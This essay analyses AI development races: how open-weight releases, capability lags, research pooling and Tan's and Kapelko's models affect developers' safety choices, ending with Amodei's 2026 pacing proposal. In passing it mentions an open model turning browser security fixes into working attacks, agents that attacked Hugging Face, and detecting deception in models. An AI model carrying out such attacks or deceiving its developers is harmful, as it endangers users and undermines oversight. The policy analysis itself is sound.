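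Open release would take away two options from a careful leader. The first is to pause. Suppose a developer can build the controls for an advanced AI only after the rest of the system works, and building them takes six months. A leader could pause to do this work and still finish first if it were a year ahead, but not if it were only a month ahead.

The leader also loses the option of using a safety measure that makes its AI perform worse. Bostrom imagined a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer with a big lead could accept the slower AI for a while and use the time to look for something better or negotiate with others. In a close race, a developer that accepted it would lose the lead to one that had not.

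More contenders also make it more likely that at least one of them is reckless. Suppose, for illustration, that each has an independent 5% chance of being willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards. The chance that at least one is willing is then 23% with five contenders and 79% with thirty. Bostrom made the same argument without numbers and added that a larger group finds it harder to coordinate.

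Bostrom doubted the argument, sometimes made by supporters of openness, that many AIs would keep each other in check. Several AIs might all fail to act in people's interests, and if their developers had started from the same published code, they might all have the same flaw.

Bostrom accepted the main argument for openness. Developers have less reason to put speed before safety if they expect to share in the benefits of AI even when they lose the race. But that expectation depends on what the winner does later, and companies change their minds. Meta released the weights of Llama 2 in 2023 but offered Muse Spark only through its own interface in April 2026, and OpenAI is less open than it was when it started. Bostrom pointed out that a developer could get the early benefits of openness and avoid the later dangers by closing up in time, but if everyone knows it can do that, its openness does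 not reassure them about who will control AGI.

The danger also depends on timing. If advanced AI is far off, anything a developer publishes now will have spread by the end of the race anyway, so publishing it makes little difference to the gap. Bostrom could reasonably say this of much research in 2016. The argument is weaker for frontier work published in 2026, when *Pacing the Frontier* says that companies may be close to automating AI research.

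Developers also cannot recall open weights. AISI points out that the developer of a closed model can monitor its use, ban users, improve its safeguards or withdraw it, and that these options are permanently lost once people have downloaded the weights. A developer that finds a dangerous flaw after an open release can warn people but cannot stop them from running the model.

### Openness about what?

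Much of this concerns openness about code, algorithms and weights. A developer can also be open about its safety methods, goals or capabilities, and these have different effects on a race.

Bostrom thought that openness about safety methods was clearly good as long as it did not reveal too much else. If one company publishes a quick way to detect deception in its models, its rivals lose less time by taking the same precaution. But a safety method can also improve the product, for example by making an AI follow instructions more reliably. Publishing a fix can also show attackers where the vulnerability was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 study in which GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of about $1,000 per attack.

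Openness about goals and governance is also fairly safe. A rival that knows who would control a company's AGI, and for what purpose, might be less afraid of losing to it. But a company with bad intentions can publish the same noble goals as everyone else. Bostrom suggested backing such statements with arrangements that give each developer a stake in the others' success, such as owning each other's shares.

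Openness about capabilities is harder to judge. It gives governments and the public time to prepare, and it helps a government see when to take over a project. But rivals also learn how close they are. In the two race models, that knowledge can make a very decisive race more dangerous.

Open-weight releases spread capability, which narrows the gap between developers, but they often don't give rivals safety methods they can use or better reasons to trust the developer. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) noted in *Beyond the Binary* that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code. They also criticised Meta for releasing its most advanced models at the time without a public assessment against the company's own safety framework.

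### When a smaller gap outweighs lower enmity

Bostrom did not calculate whether the benefit of openness is larger than the harm. The 2013 model offers a way to do it, although Armstrong and colleagues did not use it for this purpose. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety is the gap divided by the enmity, Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. Open release lowers both numbers, so what matters is which of them falls by the larger proportion:

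| | Gap | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before sharing | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Gap halves, enmity falls a little | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 70% |
| Gap halves, enmity halves | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Gap halves, enmity falls by two thirds | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.75 | 25% |

In the second row, enmity between the developers is lower than before, but they are more likely to cause a disaster. If the gap halves, enmity must also halve to keep the risk the same, and sharing makes a disaster less likely only if enmity falls further.

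There is an exception when the gap starts out larger than the enmity. A leader with a gap of 0.8 and an enmity of 0.4 already takes full precautions, and would still take them if sharing halved the gap. The model is therefore an argument for sharing when a developer is far ahead of friendly rivals, and against it when the race is close and hostile.

Sharing safety methods, by contrast, can let the leader be more careful. In the original model, a team gives up one unit of speed for each unit of safety. Suppose shared methods halve this loss. The runner-up then has to give up twice as much safety to make up the same distance, so the leader can be twice as careful. In the second row of the table, the leader's safety would rise from 0.3 to 0.6, which is higher than before the sharing began. This assumes the safety methods do not help the runner-up catch up.

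These numbers should not be taken too literally. Because the 2013 model does not include luck, the leader's safety would fall to zero if sharing removed the gap completely, unless enmity was also zero. Nobody knows how to measure enmity in the real world, let alone how much it changes when a company publishes its model weights.

Open release would probably reduce enmity most among researchers, small companies and countries that have no chance of winning, though this is a guess, and the model of the race isn't about their caution. Open weights help companies that want to use a model more than companies that want to be paid for building one, and the owners of a frontier developer could still lose their investment if a rival won and gave its model away. Openness also may not reassure hostile states much. An overview by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the possibility that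 open models help adversaries keep pace as a risk to US national security. A government that shares this concern would not be reassured by being able to download the same AGI as its adversary.

### How far behind open models are

Most estimates put the best open-weight models several months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, measures the lag with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open model. The average lag was four months, or 8 points on the index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A stricter comparison, which required the open model to score higher, gave six months. Epoch AI had previously found an average lag of three months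 for January 2023 to October 2025.

The real lag is probably longer. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones, and that companies do not always release their best closed models. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private tests and concludes that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks suggest. Interconnects, a blog about AI, adds that such comparisons use simple standard set-ups instead of the coding tools that companies train their models to use.

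AISI's figures from July 2026 cover only cybersecurity, and it warned against drawing conclusions about other capabilities. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In longer simulated attacks on computer networks, it performed like a closed model from almost seven months earlier, though AISI considers that comparison weaker because it used fewer tests. For open models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. AISI could not say whether later open models would match the sudden improvement it saw in two closed models in April 2026.

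Newer results suggest that open-weight models did not catch up quickly. AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It was the best open-weight model yet at cyberattacks but well behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In October 2026, Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months on its cybersecurity index. AISI and Epoch AI used different tests, so their July and October results do not show whether the lag grew.

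Unless an accident or a theft of secrets changes things first, a developer can therefore expect anything it builds to have a freely available equivalent in well under a year. That limits how long a lead can stay exclusive, but a lead of a few months can still be extremely valuable. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that the newest open models can do many of the coding tasks that brought Anthropic's annualised revenue to more than $65 billion. Anthropic earned that money while open models were only months behind. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, by contrast, argues that AI models are rapidly becoming interchangeable and that the race is not winner-takes-all, because the most popular model among users of the programming tool Cursor changed nearly every month in 2025. But customers who switch that often also give a company a strong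 reason to release its next model quickly.

In the race model, the leader's caution depends on the gap between it and the runner-up, which is currently another closed developer. The lag between open and closed models is a separate measure. In Epoch AI's data from May 2026, OpenAI's best model scored 159 and the best models from Google DeepMind and Anthropic scored between 156 and 157. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. The best open model, Kimi K2.6, scored 152. Removing every open model would therefore have left the leaders about as close together as before. But if OpenAI had published its best model, its closest rivals could have caught up at once.

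It is also unclear how much of the followers' progress is due to openness. The companies that publish their weights are mostly behind, and they might be just as far behind if they kept their weights secret. Published research helps them, but so do their own engineers and distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. Distillation works on closed models too, if the developer can get enough answers from them. Asia Society says that the gap between American and Chinese frontier models shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while the United States was tightening its controls on chip exports. That is evidence that the controls did not keep China far behind, but it does not show how much openness contributed.

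### DeepSeek's R1

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek openly released R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering. It rivalled OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost, according to Epoch AI. Sam Altman responded on X that OpenAI would bring some releases forward, and President Trump called DeepSeek a wake-up call for American industry. OpenAI released o3-mini eleven days after R1. Özcan and colleagues described the following months as a "tight loop", in which OpenAI and Anthropic moved ahead with new closed models and DeepSeek caught up again with an update to R1.

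This is consistent with open release making companies race, but OpenAI had already announced o3 in December 2024, so a new generation was coming whatever DeepSeek did. R1 was also cheap, good and Chinese, as well as open. If DeepSeek had kept the weights secret and sold access at the same low price, American companies would have faced much the same competitor. Openness probably made the news spread faster and the claims easier to check. American companies are less likely to have been reacting to lost business, since Cloutier and colleagues say that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work.

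The US government's response is also hard to interpret. In January 2025, Trump revoked an executive order that required developers of advanced AI to follow safety standards and report to the government. He did so on the day DeepSeek released R1, so the release cannot have been the reason. By the summer, Özcan and colleagues saw signs that the White House wanted the United States to lead the world in open-weight AI. If so, DeepSeek's open release may have led the White House to want more openness, a possibility that neither Bostrom's argument nor the 2013 model covers.

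OpenAI released an open model, gpt-oss-120b, on 5 August 2025. Two days later it released GPT-5 but kept its weights private. GPT-5 scored 150 on Epoch AI's index, while gpt-oss-120b scored 141. An open model that the Chinese company Alibaba had released in July scored 146. A leader that keeps its best model closed and releases a weaker one, as OpenAI did here, gives up little of its lead and gives its rivals little assurance that they would share in AGI.

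We don't know whether anyone gave up safety work because of R1. Altman's promise to release models sooner is some evidence of this, but a company can release sooner without testing less, by working longer hours or launching a product that was ready anyway.

### Free code and scarce chips

Anyone can copy an open model's weights for almost nothing, but running, modifying or improving a large model takes computing power. CSET pointed out that many people who can download open models lack the hardware to experiment with them on a large scale. Konwinski wants his research commons to have "frontier-scale compute" but says it would not match the budgets of the largest private laboratories. He puts the full cost of training a new frontier model in the billions of dollars.

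Epoch AI estimates that two leading open models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, took about 4 and 6 trillion trillion arithmetic operations to train. It estimates that GPT-5 took perhaps 66 trillion trillion and xAI's Grok 4 perhaps 500 trillion trillion, but marks the last two figures as speculative. This gap is unlikely to close by itself. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) argues that AI becomes more capable by using more computing power, data and electricity, so it is moving into ever larger data centres instead of spreading out as computers did from the 1970s. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the largest cloud companies' capital spending has quadrupled since the release of GPT-4, and that demand for AI output seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it.

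Being first seems to take more computing power than catching up. Kimi K2.5 came out about six months after Grok 4 and scored about the same on Epoch AI's index, apparently with roughly a hundredth of the training compute. Later developers benefit from better methods and may also learn from the leader's model.

Bostrom thought the effect of openness on who wins depends on what is in short supply. If it is hardware, sharing the code favours whoever owns the most chips, usually rich companies and powerful states. They would keep racing, and since none could keep an advantage in algorithms, each would have more reason to spend on data centres. Their unequal stocks of chips would also preserve some of the gap between them, so Bostrom's worry about an extremely close race is less serious for a leader with far more chips than anyone else.

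Openness helps small groups if ideas are in short supply. Bostrom illustrated this with a simple model in which building an AI takes a certain number of key ideas, and each researcher has a fixed chance per year of finding any one of them. If a lone researcher has about a 10% chance of finding a given idea in the time available, a team of ten has a 63% chance, 6.6 times as high. If everyone works in secret and needs three such ideas, the team is about 290 times as likely to succeed as the individual. If other people have published the first two, the team is only 6.6 times as likely. Openness therefore makes small groups serious contenders, which reduces the risk of a monopoly but makes it harder to get all the contenders to slow down.

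In *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network*, Goertzel argues that AGI development has just stopped being a race among a few laboratories to build the biggest cluster. If he is right, his decentralised network has a better chance of succeeding, but openness would also add more contestants than it otherwise would, making a coordinated slowdown harder.

### Sharing among regulated developers only

The "regulated source" proposal is meant to provide the benefits of sharing without giving the technology to everyone. A public body would set safety standards for developers and for particular uses of AI. Any developer that met these standards could join, and members would have to share their code and other knowledge with each other and withhold it from everyone else.

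Mandatory sharing would weaken one motive for racing, because a member that made a breakthrough would have to hand it over. It might also slow AI development. Bostrom noted that companies forced to share their research may invest less in it because they can no longer profit from it exclusively. He counted this as a possible drawback, but people who want to slow the race would welcome it. Sharing could also speed up development, since companies would no longer waste time duplicating each other's work.

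Sharing code would still narrow the gap between members. If it reduced their enmity proportionally less than it narrowed the gap, the leader would be under more pressure to cut safety, just as with open release. But here the regulator can set a safety floor and expel any member that falls below it. Members would stay careful mainly because of the floor, and the shared code would make membership attractive.

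An obvious objection is that regulated source could concentrate power more than closed development does. At present, anyone with enough money and chips may build a frontier model, but under this proposal they would also need the regulator's permission. If the standards suited only companies that were already large, those companies would share the frontier among themselves, as Konwinski fears. A strict ban on profits would bring the scheme close to nationalisation. Its supporters answer that clear standards, open to anyone who can meet them, would spread the technology more widely than secrecy does, and that the regulator could include scientists and civil society as well as governments. They compare it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities and helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully. But the agency does not make companies share their private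 technology, which is the new and difficult part of the proposal.

Members would also have to keep the shared code secret from everyone else. Each new member adds another place from which it could leak, and a leak of a frontier model's weights would be an unplanned open release.

Özcan and colleagues proposed a different compromise, in which developers could publish a model's weights only after showing that the risks were manageable. At the moment, one company can publish the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release. A common standard would stop the less careful company from gaining users that way. It would do less to slow the race to build the most capable model, because a developer that failed the test could keep its weights private and carry on training.

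## What happens when rivals pool their research

Voluntary pooling of research between rivals could slow AI development or speed it up, as could sharing required by a regulator. If pooling speeds it up, an agreement that makes rivals friendlier could also bring AGI sooner. Competition authorities usually count speed as a benefit. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes a 2023 European Commission regulation that lists "a quicker launch" of products among the reasons to let competitors do research together.

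### Whether cooperating firms do more research

d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, worked out when cooperation increases research and when it reduces it. In their model, two firms make the same product. Each firm first decides how much research to do and then how much to produce. A firm's research cuts its own production cost by x per unit. A share β of the results leaks out, so the rival's cost falls by βx without the rival paying anything. Economists call β the spillover.

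If each firm chooses its research separately, it does this much:

x = (a − A)(2 − β) / (4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β))

If the two firms choose their research together to maximize their joint profit, but still compete for customers afterwards, each does this much:

x = (a − A)(1 + β) / (4.5bγ − (1 + β)²)

Here a is the highest price any customer would pay, A is the cost of a unit before any research, b is how fast the price falls as the firms sell more, and γ is how fast research gets more expensive as a firm does more of it. With a − A at 1 and bγ at 2, the formulas give:

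| Spillover β | Research per firm, chosen separately | Research per firm, chosen jointly | Effect of choosing jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.263 | 0.159 | about 40% less |
| 0.5 | 0.222 | 0.222 | none |
| 0.8 | 0.175 | 0.313 | about 78% more |

When few of a firm's research results leak to its rival, its research mostly takes customers away from that rival. Two firms that decide together take this harm into account, so they do less research than they would if each decided alone. When most of the results leak, one firm's research helps the other to expand. Firms that decide together then do more research, because they take into account a benefit that a firm deciding alone would ignore. The switch happens when half of the results leak (β = 0.5), whatever the values of the other parameters.

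The table keeps β the same whether or not the firms cooperate, which is unrealistic. In a correction to their paper, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) pointed out that knowledge flows more freely between partners than between firms that don't cooperate, and that β could reach 1 if the partners had integrated laboratories. If β is 0.2 while the firms work separately and 1 once they cooperate, each firm's research rises from 0.263 to 0.4, and its production cost falls by 0.8 instead of 0.316, because it gets all of its partner's results too. If cooperation raised β only to 0.5, each firm would do less research than before (0.222), but its cost would still fall slightly further (by 0.333), so pooling can speed up progress even when every member does less research.

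AI research probably leaks easily, since open models follow the closed ones within months. This suggests that frontier developers are nearer the bottom of the table than the top, although it doesn't measure β. d'Aspremont and Jacquemin also expected basic research to leak more than product development. If that holds for AI, rivals would be more likely to speed things up by pooling their basic science than by pooling work on, say, a coding assistant.

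The model leaves out safety and any prize for being first, so it can't be used to judge whether pooling makes anyone more careful. d'Aspremont and Jacquemin treated more research as good, and calculated that the best amount for society was higher than in any of the arrangements they studied, including one where the firms also set their output together. Someone who thinks AI is already moving too fast will see the same result as a warning. d'Aspremont and Jacquemin also called their analysis "very partial" because it ignores many aspects of research.

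### Racing at an expected loss

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, added both a prize and a catastrophe. Two developers are close to AGI, and each has to decide whether to deploy it first. Tan's model uses five quantities:

- V is the value of AGI if it works safely.
- I is what it costs to deploy.
- S is the share of V that goes to the developer that comes second.
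- π is the probability that the AGI is safe.
- D is what a catastrophe would cost each developer, whichever of them caused it.

The developer that deploys first can expect (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the other can expect SπV − (1 − π)D. The expected loss from a catastrophe is the same for both, so it cancels out when a developer compares going first with going second. Going first is better when V is above I/((1 − 2S)π), however terrible the catastrophe would be. But going first is better than nobody deploying only if V is above (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π). Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region", where developers race even though the expected result is a loss.

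Suppose I is 1, S is 0.2, π is 0.8 and D is 10. The lower threshold for V is then 2.08 and the upper one is 4.69. If V is 3, going first yields −1.08 and going second yields −1.52, so each developer tries to go first, although both would be better off if neither deployed. Raising D to 100 moves the upper threshold to 32.8 but leaves the lower one at 2.08. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the range of V between the thresholds without deterring any developer.

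The region exists when D is greater than IS/((1 − 2S)(1 − π)), which is 1.67 with these values. If the winner takes everything, S is 0 and any possible catastrophe is enough for the region to exist. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) derives this condition from Tan's two thresholds. The condition in Tan's own paper also contains V and does not follow from those thresholds.

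The argument assumes that the rival will go ahead, since a developer that waits comes second only if the other one doesn't. If it were sure that its rival would also wait, it would compare −1.08 with 0 and wait, and D would matter a great deal. Inside the region, then, the developers are in an assurance game like the one Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum described. Three RAND researchers similarly found that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan replies that they modelled the time before a race starts, while he models a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other will accelerate.

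That may be a fair description of the present race, but it weakens Tan's conclusion that voluntary agreements to pause are unlikely to work because they don't change the payoffs. In an assurance game, developers need good evidence about each other more than they need new payoffs. Tan partly accepts this, writing that a leader could safely slow down if reliable monitoring showed that its rival was far from AGI. But he also expects monitoring to cause trouble near the end of the race, when a developer that sees its rival about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system first.

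Tan's preferred remedies change the payoffs. One is a deposit that a developer loses if it deploys an AGI without an independent safety certificate. In a winner-takes-all race, the deposit would have to be 2D to make the developer take into account the full harm to both sides. Tan admits that nobody could put up that much if D is the ruin of the world, though a smaller deposit would still shrink the region. The other remedy is to share the prize. In the example, the region disappears if the developer that comes second gets 40% of the value instead of 20%, because both thresholds then rise to 6.25. An agreement to pool profits could do this, but an agreement to pool research would also have to give each member a claim on what the others earned from AGI.

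### A matchmaker that charges for the danger

In a June 2026 paper, Kapelko first uses Tan's model to examine pooled research. Two laboratories that share computing power, data or design ideas both end up with more valuable AI. The total value increases by a fraction k − 1, and they split the increase equally. Sharing doesn't change either threshold, so it brings both laboratories closer to deploying. If each has a V of 1.5 and k is 1.4, sharing raises each V to 2.1, just above the 2.08 at which going first becomes the better choice, and so starts the final race to deploy.

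Kapelko wants to allow such deals but tax them. A voluntary intermediary would match laboratories that have something useful to exchange and charge them a fee equal to the expected harm each deal adds, which economists call a Pigouvian tax. The fees would fund alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend. If this research raised π fast enough, the upper threshold would fall to the lower one and the region between them would disappear.

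To calculate the fee, Kapelko borrows Tan's assumption that safety improves with time, so that π = 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is the time spent on safety research before deployment and λ is how fast that research makes progress. The value of AI grows at a rate μ. The fee is

λe^(−λτ) × 2(k − 1)/μ × D

or the safety gained from one more year of research, times the years lost through the deal, times the cost of a catastrophe. For example, let τ be five years and λ be 0.32 per year, which makes π 0.8. If V grows by 50% a year and k is 1.1, the deal brings deployment forward by 0.4 years and adds about 2.6 percentage points to the risk. With D at 10, the fee is 0.26.

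The laboratories will pay the fee only if it is less than both their joint gain, which is 0.3 if each has a V of 1.5, and the cost of arranging the deal themselves. That cost includes finding out what each can usefully offer, agreeing who owns the results, paying lawyers and checking that the other side keeps its word. Kapelko expects the fee to be well below both amounts because frontier laboratories are worth so much.

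This is doubtful for the worst dangers. The fee rises in proportion to D, but the gain from the deal does not. If D is 100 instead of 10, the fee is 2.6 for a deal that is still worth only 0.3, and nobody will sign up. Bigger deals don't help, because a larger k increases the fee and the gain by the same proportion. The intermediary would have to either charge less than the harm, which subsidizes the race, or charge the full amount and have no customers. Charging the full amount does no damage, but it raises no money for safety.

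Laboratories might also use the intermediary once and then deal with each other directly. Kapelko proposes excluding anyone caught doing so from all future deals. In the example, each laboratory pays half of the fee, so cheating once saves it about 0.13. It makes a profit of about 0.021 on an honest deal. If there is one deal per period, and the laboratory values each period's deal at 90% of the previous one, its future deals are worth about 0.19, so it stays honest. At 80%, they are worth about 0.085, so it cheats.

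Kapelko argues that frontier laboratories would value future deals highly because so few laboratories exist that they are bound to meet again. He compares them to diamond dealers, who keep each other honest by refusing to trade with cheats. But diamond dealers expect to be in business next year, while a laboratory that thinks it is a few months from AGI has few future deals to lose. As the race nears its end and the danger grows, the threat of exclusion therefore becomes weaker.

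The scheme can fail even if everyone pays, because alignment research can also make AI more capable. Kapelko uses ρ for the share of the fund's effort that in practice goes into capability. The fund can close the region before a developer deploys only if ρ is below

τΓα / (τΓα + L\*κ)

where Γ measures how far the developers still are from deploying, L\* how much safety is still missing, α how strongly the money speeds up safety research, and κ how strongly any leakage speeds up capability. With the numbers used so far, and α equal to κ, the limit is about 65% if V is now 0.5, and only about 17% if V is already 1.5. An intermediary that starts late therefore has to choose its projects much more carefully.

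Above the limit, the scheme fails no matter how many deals it arranges or how much it collects in fees. In a stricter version of the calculation, any leakage defeats the scheme once there are enough deals, because leakage grows in proportion to the number of deals, while the time needed to make AI safe shrinks only with the square root of that number. Kapelko proposes checking how closely progress on each project tracks general capability before funding it. He accepts that some leakage would remain, since researchers still disagree about how much studying models' inner workings helps safety.

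Each deal raises V immediately, which is why the scheme charges a fee. But when Kapelko works out whether the fund can win its race against the developers, he counts the leakage from the fund and not these jumps. With the jumps included, even a fund with no leakage could lose. The jumps also undermine his claim that, at worst, the scheme would be no worse than the way donors and governments fund alignment research today, since their grants don't come with a deal that brings AGI closer.

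The scheme is one author's untested theory. Kapelko concedes that there is no accepted way to estimate D or the other numbers in the fee. Members would set the fee through a system of delegated votes, so the companies that pay it would have a say in its size. He doesn't expect American and Chinese government programmes to trade through the intermediary, because export controls and similar restrictions already rule out most such deals. These problems don't undermine the observation that pooling harms outsiders and that the companies doing the pooling have no reason to take that harm into account.

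### Pooling only the safety work

A simpler way to avoid speeding up the race is to share safety work and keep the rest private. Askell and colleagues recommended something close to this in 2019. They used "cooperation" to mean that each company maintains an acceptable level of safety work in the expectation that the others will too. The companies could keep competing over everything else.

One proposal is for rivals to look for research problems whose solutions would help them all, such as ways to prove that an AI system behaves as specified, common benchmarks, datasets for safety research, and defences against fake audio and video. Its proponents admitted that such joint work was rare. Researchers find it hard to separate their code and data from their company's product plans, and managers may not want to publish early.

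Joint safety research affects all five factors that, according to "The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development", make cooperation more likely. A shared solution to a safety problem makes it easier to be careful, so a careful company loses less if its rival is careless, and the careless rival gains less. Working together also lets each company see what the others are doing, which builds trust and makes clearer the harm a reckless race could do. A joint project with public benefits gives everyone more to gain from cooperating.

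Reducing the time needed for testing can change what companies A and B from the first example choose. Each wanted three months for testing, and each would get 4 by releasing early while the other tested, leaving the other with 1. Suppose they build a shared set of tests that takes one month. The head start is now shorter, so the early company might get 2.8 and the careful one 2.2. Each company is then better off testing whatever the other does, without either having to promise anything. If the other tests, testing gets it 3 instead of 2.8, and if the other releases early, testing gets it 2.2 instead of 2. But if the shared tests were only half as helpful, so that the early company got 3.4 and the careful one 1.6, both would still release early.

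Tan's model gives another reason to share safety methods. If a developer thinks its own AGI would be safe with a probability of 0.8 and its rival's with a probability of 0.7, it has an extra reason to go first. Tan calls this the saviour premium, and it equals 0.1 × D, where D is the size of the catastrophe. The developers most frightened of AGI may therefore race hardest, if they think they are more careful than their rivals. Two developers that used the same safety methods and had tested each other's models would each find it harder to believe that its own AGI would be safer.

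Felstead lists several kinds of safety work that rival laboratories could share, and they differ in how much they would do about racing:

- Shared evaluations can find dangerous behaviour that a developer's own tests would miss. They also give the companies a common standard, so that a claim to have tested a model means the same thing from each of them.
- Incident reports let one company learn from another's accident or near miss. A company that publishes its failures alone embarrasses itself in front of customers, so it has more reason to report if its rivals must do the same. Tan would not expect the reports to slow anyone down merely by showing that AI is dangerous. They would have to teach developers how to make it safer, or lead to new rules.
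- Security methods protect models from theft. They are probably the least likely to speed up the race, since a better lock on the weights does not make the model more capable, and preventing theft helps a careful leader keep its lead.
- Pooled computing power would let smaller laboratories run demanding safety tests. It would also need close supervision, because the same chips can train a more capable model.

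Safety research may be hard to keep separate from other research. *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D*, a later economics paper, models firms that do joint and private research at the same time. The information they share for joint work also helps their private work, and each kind of research encourages the other. A pool for safety research could therefore speed up members' private work on capability even if nobody breaks the agreement, much like the leakage Kapelko describes but without the fee.

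Companies that only publish their safety findings may also end up doing less safety research. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, raising β, the share of each firm's research that benefits its rival, from 0.2 to 0.8 makes each firm do a third less research if it still decides alone. The total benefit to each firm stays at 0.316, because the extra results from its rival only offset its own cut in research. If the two firms decide together at a β of 0.8, the benefit is 0.563. The model is about production costs, so this is only an analogy, but it suggests that a joint safety budget would achieve more than publishing alone.

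In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for alignment in a pilot exercise, and OpenAI published its findings. The pilot showed that two close competitors can arrange such tests. Regular tests before release would do more to discourage racing, because each company would know that a rival was going to look for problems it had missed.

Much of the other joint work goes through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members in 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It has a fund for independent safety research, and in March 2025 it announced a voluntary agreement for members to share information. Felstead notes that very few details of how this works are public. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether members share anything they would rather keep to themselves. The forum also doesn't include xAI or any Chinese developer, so a member worried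 about being overtaken by one of them has the same reason to hurry as before.

Felstead thinks direct dealings between laboratories could go deeper than the Forum, with binding commitments and a practical exchange of expertise. He argues that they would reduce hostility and give each laboratory a stake in the others' safety. Less hostility would help, but nobody has measured whether joint testing reduces it. Askell and colleagues suggested starting small and opening up in steps, so that no company would gain much by cheating at any one step. Repeated dealings also discourage cheating, because a company that cheats can expect the others to retaliate later. Askell and colleagues warned that distrust can build up the same way trust does, with each company holding back a little more because the other did.

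Older industries have had mixed results with this sort of cooperation. American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants and spreads good practice among them. Chemical companies have a similar programme called Responsible Care. Askell and colleagues report that people generally consider the nuclear institute more successful, and suggest this may be because a government regulator oversees it and can impose real penalties. If they are right, pooled safety work is more likely to last when an outsider can punish members that stop doing their share.

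Most of the items on Felstead's list help a developer find out that a model is dangerous but leave the developer free to release it anyway. The exception is an agreement to pause development whenever a model crosses a set danger threshold. This would do the most to restrain a race, but it is also the most likely to raise antitrust concerns, because competitors would be agreeing to hold back their products.

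## Whether competing companies may agree to slow down

Agreeing to pause became a practical question on 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face could have done catastrophic damage if they had been more capable. He thought that an extra year or two for alignment research, before models reach critical capabilities, could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed three steps:

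- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four levels of ambition for China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

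Only the second step requires rival companies to agree with each other. A company can take the first step, letting evaluators in, on its own, and Anthropic committed to doing so immediately. The third step is up to governments. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, the second step could include limits on the computing power used for training or on the use of AI to improve AI. Amodei acknowledged that some of this would be legally difficult, and suggested in a footnote that governments could help by mediating or by waiving antitrust restrictions.

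### How the other companies responded

Sam Altman agreed that the industry should pace frontier development and said that OpenAI would also let in evaluators. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out that neither man had endorsed the whole plan. Musk also said that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Withholding capabilities would slow releases but not the race itself. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the chief executives who endorsed "variations" of the proposal within hours.

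Anthropic has since started working with embedded evaluators, as Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It has also postponed its next big training run by at least six weeks. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that the company plans to try waiting 14 days before using a newly trained model to help develop later ones. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The difference suggests roughly how much longer he would have Anthropic wait if its rivals had to wait too.

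OpenAI answered the second essay within hours. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News's *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

By then Amodei had shifted his emphasis from agreement between companies to law. In September, the second step was for companies to coordinate, but in November he described it as governments and industry working together to govern the pace of AI. He also outlined federal legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators and the waiting period, and would allow the government to block training or deployment when a model's safeguards were inadequate for its capabilities.

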